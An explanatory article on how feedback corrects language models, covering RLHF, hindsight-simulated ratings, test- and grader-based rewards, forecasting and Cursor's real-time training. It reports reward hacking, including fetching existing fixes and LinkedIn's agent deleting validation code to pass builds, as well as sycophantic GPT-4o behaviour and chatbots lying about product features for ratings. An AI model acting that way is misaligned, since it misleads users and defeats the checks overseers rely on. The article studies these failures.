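# Expert review and real-world feedback as ways to correct language models

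## How does feedback correct a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the program uses billions of numbers, called weights, to compute how probable every possible next token is. A developer sets the weights by training the model on a very large body of text, but this initial training does not guarantee true or useful output. Models cite sources that do not exist, write programs that do not run, and get a figure wrong in otherwise sensible advice.

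Feedback is information about an output that arrives after the model has produced it. It corrects the model only if it leads to a change that makes an error less likely. A correction channel is the whole process from the error to that change. Someone or something has to detect the error, diagnose its cause, repair it, and check that the repair worked.

### An answer, a product or a set of weights

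People use "correcting the model" for three different repairs. When a user objects to a wrong figure and gets a better one, only that answer is corrected, and the next user may well get the same mistake. A company can also change the product around the model, including the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation), its memory (the notes it keeps about a user), and its tools (the databases, calculators and search engines it can call). Such a change reaches every user at once and does not change the model's weights. Finally, the developer can train the model further, which changes the weights and alters behaviour everywhere, sometimes in areas nobody meant to change.

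OpenAI used two of these repairs in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt late that night, which quickly softened the behaviour. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. This brought back the old weights, whereas repairing the new ones would have required more training.

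Not everyone has all three options. In *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023) compare the model to a patient, the source of feedback to a doctor and the repair to a treatment, which can be applied to the output or to the model itself. They also note that retraining a giant closed model is often infeasible. A hospital that rents such a model can correct its answers and change the system around it, but depends on the vendor to change the model itself.

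### How training turns a judgement into weights

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of material. In supervised fine-tuning that material consists of questions with good answers attached, and training adjusts the weights until answers like these become more probable. The human enters here as an author. (Increasingly the author is another model; OpenAI says it uses responses from both.)

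Judging an answer is quicker than writing one, so developers also collect preference comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The resulting record contains only the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one.

Those records train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would pick. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula turns two scores into a probability:

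P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean that a person is equally likely to pick either answer; a lead of 2 for answer A means about an 88% chance that they pick A. Training raises the scores of the answers people chose relative to those they rejected. *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey by Wu (2025), describes the trained reward model as a proxy for human judgement. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what somebody really wants.

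Reinforcement learning uses the scores. The language model writes several answers to a question, the reward model gives each a number (the reward), and the training algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many times. No person needs to read these answers; the human feedback comes only from earlier comparisons, possibly of an older model's outputs. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

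Some methods shorten this process. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. For mathematics and code, a simple rule can supply the reward by checking whether the answer matches the correct one or the program passes its tests. A rubric, which is a professional's written list of weighted criteria, can also supply the reward.

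A comparison records which answer is better but not why. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues tried to use the reasons as well, by writing critiques of 100 machine-made summaries. They had the model revise each summary using its critique, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the best revisions. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones about 51% of the time, which is a tie given the five-point margin of error. Only the largest models of the time, with 175 billion parameters (weights), could follow a critique with any regularity.

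Researchers have since combined the idea with reinforcement learning. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, argue that a single score per attempt doesn't show which part of the attempt earned it. Their method shows the model an error message or a judge's comment, measures how the model's predictions change, and trains that change into the weights. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a similar aim. The model uses a critique to turn a wrong first attempt into a correct second one, and training then adjusts the weights so that it answers correctly the first time, without a critique.

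### One wrong dose, followed through

In a hypothetical case, a doctor asks an assistant built on a language model for a child's dose of a drug. The label sets the dose at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the child weighs 14 kilograms, so the right dose is 140 milligrams. But the clinic's database stores the weight in pounds, as 31, and sends the model the number without the unit. The model multiplies correctly and answers 310 milligrams, more than double the right dose.

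This error is a particular problem in children's medicine. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* explains that children's doses depend on weight, age and maturity, that doctors often extrapolate them from adult literature, and that a small child cannot recognise or refuse a wrong one. Someone else, such as a pharmacist, has to detect the error, and if she misses it, no feedback reaches the model. A second AI tool would be an unreliable replacement for her. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini on 60 children's prescriptions in two languages. Their accuracy at spotting medication errors ranged from 53.3% to 93.3%, and all four tools were right in both languages on only 23 of the 60 prescriptions.

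When a pharmacist changes a model's dose from 310 to 140, the correction protects that patient but doesn't show why the model was wrong. From the corrected figure alone, an engineer could suspect bad arithmetic, an adult dose or a misread label. A thumbs-down would give the engineer even less information. Only someone who checks the model's input will find that the patient's weight was given in pounds instead of kilograms.

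A repair fails if it addresses the wrong cause. If the vendor blames arithmetic and fine-tunes the model on thousands of multiplications, the next child gets the same overdose, because the multiplication was not at fault. The simplest good repair is to change the product so that it sends the unit with the weight. Training the model to request the unit when it is missing would also help, and would protect other clinics.

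The next step is to re-check the correction. An engineer in a hurry might add a line that divides every weight by 2.2. The 31-pound child would then get the right dose, but a child at another clinic, whose weight was already in kilograms, would get less than half of what she needs. Repeating only the original case would miss this new error, which appears only when someone tests both kinds of record.

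With the GPT-4o update, correction failed at a different stage, between detection and repair. Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the general evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and none of the company's deployment tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update without acting on the testers' reports, and later said that launching had been the wrong call.

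### Where the signal comes from, and what makes it good

Action-guided feedback comes from acting on an output and observing the result, as when a nurse enters the 310 milligrams and the dispensing system rejects the order, or a programmer runs the code and it crashes. In expert review, a person qualified in the field judges the output, as the pharmacist did. Failure pressure is slower and less precise. A bad output leads to a lawsuit, a lost customer or a withdrawn product, which pushes someone to change something. A developer can also score the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, such as 500 dosing questions with known answers.

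For comparing such signals, the most useful yardstick comes from the people who build Alibaba's Qwen models. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, asks three things of any check on a model's work. Scalability means that a developer can produce the signal cheaply in the quantity that training needs. Faithfulness is the share of the user's true intent that the signal reflects. Robustness means that the signal stays faithful across varied and hostile inputs, and also while training keeps making the model better at pleasing it. In the team's judgement most existing checks manage two of the three:

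| Check | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable tests of code | Yes | Covers a thin layer of intent | Relatively |
| A language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger model learns to exploit it |
| Review by human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

The reasoning behind the table is that every automatic check is a proxy, because nobody can measure intent directly. People often cannot fully say what they want until they see a result that violates it. The Qwen Team examined programming tasks and found some whose tests required a typo as the correct output, and others whose tests checked something unrelated to the stated task. Training then widens the gap between the check and the intent, because the model also learns ways to raise its reward without doing the task, such as fetching the official fix from the internet. This is called reward hacking.

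Expert review does not scale to the number of answers a language model can produce in training. If a training run samples eight answers to each of 100,000 questions, one expert spending five minutes on each answer would need more than thirty working years to review all 800,000. Reward models use a few human judgements to score that many outputs, but this risks over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising after the real quality has begun to fall.

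The other half of the verdict, that expert review is faithful and robust, has less support. The team goes on to study tests, rubric-based judges, user feedback and an automated agent as reward designs, but not expert review, so its high rating of experts rests on argument. The argument is plausible, though the OpenAI testers complicate it, because their feedback was faithful but too vague to outweigh a chart.

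### Why the signal has to come from outside

Having a model review its own answers is inexpensive and sometimes works, but the same weights produce both the answer and the review. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the author's blind spots, and that internal feedback cannot identify knowledge the model lacks. In the dosing case, the model could not have discovered that 31 meant pounds by rereading its answer.

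Much of the difficulty seems to lie in finding the error. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that models are worse at detecting their own mistakes than at correcting them. Small models may be weak at both. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) gives them the correct answer and asks them to find and fix their reasoning errors, because a model that fails with the answer is unlikely to succeed without it. Longer reasoning did not solve the problem in those tests, and past some point it was associated with lower accuracy.

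Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, ran the direct comparison between models that look for their own faults and models that hear what the faults are. They assembled 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including essay questions from the California bar exam, and gave each a checklist of about ten yes-or-no requirements. Another model, GPT-4.1, did the grading, and an answer passed only if it met every requirement. Thirty-four models had five turns each. In one condition the model merely had the chance to improve its answer. In the other it received the list of requirements it had just failed. Percentages of answers that passed, for five of the models:

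| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, left alone | Fifth turn, told what failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their absolute scores are surely out of date. The main finding is the gap between the last two columns. Two further tests narrow down its cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it was given the complete checklist in advance without being told which items it had failed. When models were told about half of the requirements, they addressed those but still struggled with the rest.

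Lee and colleagues conclude that the models can fix faults but can't identify them on their own. Another possible explanation is that the models didn't know what the examiner wanted. The question may have left this open, and a model would struggle to find faults by a standard it had never seen, whereas the checklist provides that standard. Because the same checklist was used for both feedback and grading, the right-hand column shows the most that feedback could achieve with a perfectly informed reviewer. These points don't show that self-review works, but they suggest that experts help partly by supplying the standard.

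Self-correction sometimes works. Claude Sonnet 4 improved its own answers on a mathematics competition where it already did fairly well, and Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points unaided on RefineBench's law problems. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, did most of its checking during the first attempt. On later turns, its reasoning shrank by around 70%, and it mostly confirmed what it had already written.

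### When the record of a failure invites a repeat

So an outside signal is necessary, but a model, especially a small one, may not be able to use it. An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools. When a call fails, the software around the model usually adds the failed call and the error message to the transcript and lets the model continue, on the assumption that it will try something else. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured how often this assumption holds.

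He took six small models, from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and froze them at a moment of decision in a simulated office with twelve tools. The wrong calls came from damaging a correct call in a fixed way, by dropping an argument or misspelling a tool's name, so that every model faced identical mistakes. He then computed how probable the model made the wrong call before the attempt and after the failure was on record:

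corrective gain = log P(failed call, before) − log P(failed call, after)

A positive gain means that the feedback worked. The gain was negative for all six models. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54 after the failure. When the model always took its most probable next token, it reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. The gain was also negative for the three models tested on program repair, where the error messages came from a real Python interpreter.

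To find out why models repeat failed calls, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the system had recorded the call. Most of the effect remained. The wording of the call in the transcript, which the model tends to copy, accounted for 83% of the effect. The error message itself did little to raise or lower the chance of a repeat, and neither a more detailed message nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls made a measurable difference. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong cut exact repeats to 2% or less in every model.

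He also let one model, with half a billion parameters, work freely through 24 tasks. Under the standard arrangement, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated earlier failures. Deleting the failed step and starting afresh raised this to 80%, because the same model in the same situation does the same thing. Blocking the failed text outright lowered it to 8%, but the model still solved 42% of the tasks, no more than before, so preventing repeated errors was evidently not enough to produce more right answers. The description of the failure did not raise task success either. One passage of the paper reports that it did, but the paper's table shows a fall from 42% to 33%, which is within the noise for so few tasks.

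The effect shrank in the larger model of each family, and Gumaan leaves open whether it holds for frontier models. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) partly answer this with a different test in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. They asked 19 models to meet requirements that a program can verify completely, such as an exact word count or a list of forbidden words. After each draft, the program correctly reported every remaining violation, for up to eight revisions. By the end, GPT-5.6 Sol met all requirements in 99.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, and Qwen3 1.7B, the lowest scorer, in 17.4%.

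Model size does not fully explain the range of results. Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, ahead of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, and the 175-billion-parameter threshold of 2022 clearly no longer holds. Better first drafts do not explain the range either. When Jiang and colleagues gave several models the same draft to revise, Llama 3.1 8B still beat the others by 42 to 77 percentage points. One Qwen model, told to cut ten words or add twenty, typically left the word count unchanged. In failed runs, models often resubmitted an earlier draft word for word, and runs in which this happened were much less likely to recover. Removing the earlier conversation changed how often models stopped repeating drafts, but it did not reliably raise the share of runs that finished correctly.

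## What does acting on an answer show that reading it does not?

Acting on an answer shows the actual result, whereas a reader can judge only the result the answer leads them to expect. A shopper who is told that a cheap television has 8K resolution (a very sharp picture) is happy with the advice until they set it up at home and see an ordinary picture. If a developer collects the shopper's rating before delivery, training rewards the model for raising the shopper's expectations, which a false claim can do as easily as a true one.

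*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines this delay through theory and experiments. Its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, differs from ordinary RLHF mainly in that evaluators give feedback after seeing what came of the advice, rather than at the end of the conversation.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

In the theory, U is the eventual value of the advice to the user, and s is the set of facts that determine that value, such as whether television A has 8K resolution. The variable z is the user's state of mind at the end of the conversation, which determines what the user does next.

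foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

In the foresight value, b is the user's belief about the facts, which the conversation has just shaped. A person who rates a chat as it ends reports something like this value. In the hindsight value, P is the prediction made by a world model, a program that estimates what will happen once the user acts, and w is the information the prediction is based on. The developer can leave the conversation out of w.

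Suppose a television without 8K is worth −1 to the buyer and the cheapest one with 8K is worth 1. A buyer who gives television A an even chance of having 8K values it at 0. The chatbot then falsely says that A has 8K, and the buyer's confidence rises to 95%. The foresight value of buying A is now 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. A world model that has not seen the conversation may be imperfect too, and might give A a 10% chance, which makes the hindsight value −0.80. But nothing the chatbot writes can change that 10% estimate. The lie still leads the buyer to buy A, which lowers the chatbot's reward in hindsight.

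In the experiments, the evaluator sees the conversation along with the simulated outcome, so pleasing wording could still sway the rating.

Liang and colleagues also bound the error an evaluator can make when comparing two models by looking only N periods ahead. If each period counts γ times as much as the one before, the error is at most γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 10. Looking ahead ten periods can leave an error of 3.1, while fifty periods leave less than 0.05. A buyer can see a television's resolution on the first evening, so a short wait is enough, but the value of a training course may take years to show.

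### How a false claim wins a top rating

The experiments score each purchase by a simple rule. A buyer who buys nothing scores 0, and one whose purchase lacks the required feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the lowest price at which the feature was available, divided by the price the buyer paid. For a buyer who needs 8K:

| Purchase | Price | Has 8K? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | No | −1 |
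| B | 900 | Yes | 900/900 = 1 |
| C | 1,200 | Yes | 900/1,200 = 0.75 |
| Nothing | – | – | 0 |

The training data come from comparisons between two shops, each with its own chatbot. One chatbot falsely claims that A has 8K, and the other truthfully recommends B. When the chats end, a buyer who believes the first chatbot thinks they have found an 8K television for 500 instead of 900. They have good reason to give five stars out of five and to prefer the first shop, although its advice scores −1 and the second shop's scores 1. The preference reverses only if someone checks the television's actual resolution before the rating is given.

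Lying raises a chatbot's immediate ratings even more when nothing on sale meets the customer's requirement, because an honest answer would then be only bad news. In one published example, the model trained on immediate ratings told the customer that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The model trained with hindsight said that none of the three had it.

### What each kind of feedback did to the models

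Liang and colleagues tested chatbot advice on online shopping, restaurants, and online courses. Each conversation offered three options with a price and eight features, which only the chatbot could see. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small models from Meta. For each kind of advice, the team generated 10,000 preference pairs for training and 1,000 for validation, and kept another 1,200 cases for testing.

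A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer during training, chose the purchase, simulated the outcome and gave the feedback, with no human involved. To check how well the model stood in for people, the team showed ten of the scenarios to human participants, thirty for each. The model's preferred shop matched the majority's every time, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. This suggests the model was a reasonable substitute for people in the shopping task, though ten scenarios is a very small sample.

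With immediate feedback, the training curves for satisfaction and true utility moved apart. Satisfaction climbed steadily while utility fell below zero. With hindsight feedback, both rose. These are the final values for Llama-2-7B in the shop, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
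| Reinforcement learning | After simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimisation | After simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

No purchase scores below −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed, though they were almost perfectly satisfied at the time. Reinforcement learning did more damage than direct preference optimisation, presumably because it keeps generating new answers and searching for ones that raise the score.

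The world model did not have to be good. Utility under reinforcement learning still reached 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes. This fits the theory, in which a world model's errors do little harm as long as the chatbot can't influence them.

Training on immediate feedback also did harm outside shopping. On HaluEval, a benchmark of made-up facts, Llama-3-8B answered 57% of the question-answering items correctly before this training, 50% after training on immediate feedback, and 58% after training with hindsight.

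The final test used 200 human participants, who each shopped in one of ten scenarios. Half used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

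| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on the spot (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants gave the two chatbots almost the same ratings at the end of the chat, so a company that chose between them by such ratings would have had no reason to avoid the worse one. The participants were real people, but their outcomes were staged, because the experimenters had assigned the requirement and nobody paid for a television.

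Hindsight did not make the chatbots fully honest either. In a failure case that Liang and colleagues publish, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at 950 and 770 dollars. The chatbot named only the expensive one and called it the only option that met the requirement. The customer bought it, and the racks did adjust. The outcome did not reveal the unnecessary 180 dollars, because buyers learn only about the item they bought. The team calls this partial hindsight. It also tried full hindsight, in which the evaluator sees every option. This aligned ratings and utility more closely, but few real customers ever see every option.

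### Can a language model play the customer?

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) retested the two fine-tuned Llama models from this work on the shopping task and on wider sets of questions. It reports further evidence that RLHF makes models indifferent to truth. Because it reused the trained models, it does not show whether another team starting from scratch would get the same result, and no independent replication seems to have appeared.

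*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in user ratings on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or decisions. Ratings fell below average when users had acted against their own values, but not when they had only come to believe something false.

The simulated customer is the weaker part of the evidence. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones, using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and clients of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment. At several points in a conversation, a language model received the real transcript so far and wrote the client's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

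The simulated messages were on average only 0.09 too high for clients who eventually paid, but 0.40 too high for those who did not. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of these messages and seemed to be weighing the offer in 21.9%, while simulated non-buyers resisted in 13.5% and seemed to be weighing the offer in 40.1%. Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient made it less eager overall, but mostly when it simulated eventual buyers, whose messages were already close to the real ones.

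According to Chen, earlier checks had this blind spot because they assigned goals to participants. A participant told to buy a flight never really decides against it. The same objection applies to the 95% match in the shopping study, where every customer arrived with a requirement to fill. Simulated hindsight seems trustworthy when the outcome is a fact in a product table, and much less so when the outcome depends on whether a person loses interest.

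### Research ideas before and after the experiment

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compares reading ideas with acting on them, using real research projects rather than a simulation. In an earlier experiment, experts had read research ideas about language models and rated those written by an AI system above those written by human researchers. The new study recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out, without naming its source. The AI system had written 24 of the ideas and people had written 19. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

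| Mean score (1 to 10) | AI idea, as read | AI idea, carried out | Human idea, as read | Human idea, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores fell much more for the AI ideas than for the human ones on every measure, and that result is solid. The AI ideas also scored lower than the human ones after the work was done, but with 43 projects that difference could be due to chance.

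Experts judged the ideas both times, so a lack of expertise can't explain the change. The later reviewers had experimental results and weighed more factors, which exposed weaknesses that were hard to see in a proposal. The ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and newer models may well propose better ones. Finding out would still take an experiment, because scores before and after the work were only weakly related.

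### Code, where acting is cheap

With software, acting on an answer means running the code, which usually takes seconds or minutes and doesn't require a customer. This is why developers have taken feedback from acting on answers furthest in programming.

The cheapest signal arrives before the program runs at all. A compiler translates a program into a form the machine can execute and lists the errors that stand in the way. A language server gives a programmer's editor similar information while she types. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes to turn these messages into a reward after every step an agent takes:

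reward = w₁ × (errors removed) + w₂ × (gain in safety of the edit) + w₃ × (gain in certainty about which code the agent means) − w₄ × (1 if a tool failed, otherwise 0)

In one example from the paper, a step removes three errors, raises safety by 1 and certainty by 0.24, and no tool fails. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the reward is 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.024 = 1.924. The agent learns which step helped without waiting for the whole task to be judged. But deleting a faulty function would also remove its errors, and Zhang intends the reward to supplement one for finishing the task.

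Test suites come closer to the real goal, because they run the program and compare what it does with what it should do. For the experiments in *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team made tasks from past repairs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They removed each repair and kept its tests. To be usable, the tests had to fail on the broken program and pass on the repaired one. Some faulty tasks still got through, and they were much more common among the problems that a model never solved, so a failed test was sometimes a sign that the test itself was faulty. Filtering out such tasks improved the trained model on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

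Tests check the final program but not how the agent arrived at it, so the team reviewed whole runs, including every command the agent ran and every file and web page it opened. About 4% of runs retrieved an existing solution, and 72.3% of these passed, compared with 60.0% of runs overall.

As a remedy, the team added a monitor that looks for such shortcuts during training and reduces the reward when it finds one. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads fresh runs and adds any new tricks to the monitor's list. These are the average results on three benchmarks of software repair, where the last row is the sum of the two above it:

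| Share of runs | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor passed more tests but honestly solved a third fewer problems, so anyone who looked only at the total would have picked that model. The fall from 28.57% to 0.56% should be treated with some caution, though, because the monitor used in training was also used to count the shortcuts, and any it missed would count as honest solutions.

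### Graders that use the web page

A web page can run without errors and still look wrong or have a dead button, so passing tests is weak evidence that the page is good. The Qwen Team compared several automatic graders for web pages. The static graders examine screenshots of the page, and one version also examines its source code. The interactive grader plans a list of actions, such as clicking a menu or filling in a form. A program then carries them out in a real browser and records what happens, and a language model scores the recording and the code against a rubric.

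Models trained with the interactive grader as the reward scored higher on tests than those trained with static graders. Under the static graders, models learned to write longer and longer code for styling and animation, which raised their scores more than it improved the pages. Code length stayed stable under the interactive grader, where extra code earns little if clicking a button still does nothing.

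The team also generated four candidate pages per task with an intermediate model, kept the ones the interactive grader approved, and fine-tuned the model on them. Its score on an internal benchmark with human evaluators rose from 78 to 84. The baseline was the same model before fine-tuning, so the result does not show how much filtering with a static grader would have raised the score.

The grader plans all its clicks in advance, because reacting to each screen would cost more and let errors build up. It can therefore miss a fault that appears only after an unplanned step, whereas a user who cares about the page would try other steps.

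### An agent that removed the check

LinkedIn tried outcome-based training on its own software. When a proposed change to a program fails to build (the automatic process that assembles and checks the program stops with an error), an agent tries to repair it. For *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues (2025) collected about 1,000 such failures. In the full system, the agent earned a reward of 1 if the build succeeded and a language model confirmed that the repair hadn't reduced the tests' coverage, and 0 otherwise.

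The full system was too slow for reinforcement learning, so the team trained the agent in a simplified version with that second check switched off, relying on occasional inspection by hand. After 1,000 training steps, the agent solved 24% of test problems in the simplified version, up from 17%. After 3,000 steps, its success rate reached 65%, and the team found that it did this by removing validation code, the part of the build that could fail.

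The build result was accurate each time. The program did build, but no longer for a reason that anyone cared about. An outcome can correct a model only on what somebody measures, and here the team had measured whether the build passed and had stopped measuring whether the checks were still there. In the dishwasher case, the simulated buyer learned about the racks and not about the cheaper machine. Acting on an output rules out errors that contradict the observed result and leaves the rest alone. (Code that passes every test can also be something a project's maintainers would refuse to accept.)

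The outcome of an action can also change over time. When Zhu and colleagues re-ran old repairs that had once worked, 40% no longer built, because other software that the programs relied on had changed. About 1% of the old failures now succeeded without any repair. Freezing the versions of that software made around 20% of the failed repairs work. What the agent learned in the simplified version barely helped in the full one, so a model may need to learn from outcomes under the same conditions in which it will later work.

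### Forecasts that reality has settled

Outside software, the most developed form of this training uses forecasts. A model estimates the probability that something will happen, the date passes, and the answer is public. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters this way, with the reward

R = −(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This is the negative of the Brier score, an established measure of forecasting error. A forecast of 80% earns −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it doesn't.

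Because the score is based on squared error, forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores −0.21 on average, while a forecast of 95% scores about −0.27. An eloquent justification doesn't raise the score, since nobody reads it. *AlphaBet* (2026) extends the same guarantee to agents that revise a forecast over several dates and are scored at each one.

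In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to forecast events whose outcomes were already known, while hiding information from after the forecast date. Training improved the model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The trained model also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

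The reward still has to fit the task. When the model must name an answer instead of giving a probability for a yes-or-no question, the Brier score does little to reward attempts at hard questions, because a correct guess with low confidence hardly changes the score. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which used about 50,000 questions created for the purpose, added a separate reward for correct answers. The model then answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of cases, and its accuracy improved without worsening its Brier score.

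Long training on outcomes can also push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, as *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns. It treats such forecasts as a sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. This can happen even under a scoring rule that punishes overconfidence, because each recorded outcome is either yes or no, and a model trained repeatedly on the same questions may learn those answers instead of the probabilities.

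A related problem is that the model may remember an answer instead of predicting it. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the text on which a model first trained may contain the answer to a question that resolved last year. It recommends testing on questions that were still open during training. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on open questions, rewarding the model once the events have occurred. Over eight consecutive days of training, accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved. The survey lists sparse, late rewards among the main difficulties of this method.

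### How far this reaches beyond software

Forecasts are unusually easy to check because nobody has to run an experiment to produce the outcome, and the model's prediction doesn't affect it. The wording of a proposal can't change a laboratory result either, but somebody has to run the experiment first. Si and colleagues paid their researchers 20 dollars an hour plus a 600-dollar bonus, so an average project cost around 2,660 dollars, excluding computing and reviews, and took up to three months. Reinforcement learning needs thousands of outcomes. At that price, 10,000 would cost over 26 million dollars, and the model that proposed the ideas would be out of date before the results came in.

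Simulation is one way to avoid the cost of a real experiment, and it works best where somebody already knows the facts that decide the outcome. To simulate a new drug or an untested business plan, the simulator's builders would already have to know what the experiment is meant to discover.

Another limitation of advice, which more money only partly removes, is that people who follow it see only the outcome of the choice they made. A forecaster, by contrast, sees the true answer to every question. A patient who recovers on the recommended drug does not learn whether another would have worked faster, and one who stays ill does not learn whether any drug would have helped. Finding out requires comparing many patients, preferably assigned to treatments at random.

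## Can everyday use of a model serve as feedback for training it?

Few developers could pay for 10,000 research projects, but their customers act on a model's answers all day at their own expense. A programmer accepts a suggested line and deletes it ten minutes later. Somebody else asks the same question three times in different words. The software around the model can record all of this, and developers have several ways to train on it:

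| What the user leaves behind | How a developer can train on it |
|---|---|
| A thumbs up or down | It becomes a score for that answer, or material for a reward model that predicts such scores |
| A reply: a complaint, the same request in new words, or simply the next task | A language model labels the reply as approval, rejection or neither, and training makes the preceding work more or less likely |
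| A suggestion accepted or dismissed | It serves as a known good or bad example for correcting an automatic grader |
| Code kept, changed or deleted | Edits that survive earn a reward, or the surviving code becomes the answer to imitate |

A trace becomes a reward only through a rule that somebody writes, and small flaws in that rule have had large effects.

### A new model every five hours

Cursor sells a code editor with a built-in agent that can run on the company's own model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company retrains Composer on its users' behaviour:

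1. The editor records how users respond to the current version's work, until the company has billions of tokens of interaction.
2. A data pipeline distils these records into rewards.
3. The training program works out how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Engineers run the new version through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to see whether it has become worse at anything.
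5. If the results are good, the company deploys the new version and starts collecting again.

One round takes about five hours. This speed keeps the feedback on-policy, or nearly so, meaning users are reacting to the version being trained. A complaint about last month's model may concern a mistake the current one no longer makes. According to Jackson and colleagues, stale data would also raise the risk of over-optimisation. Even fresh data is so noisy that training needs large batches to make any progress.

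Developers mainly train coding models in simulated environments, and this works well because a computer is easy to simulate. The person directing the agent is much harder to simulate, which is Cursor's reason for using live customers. (Chen's simulated matchmaking clients, who were too eager to buy, support the point.)

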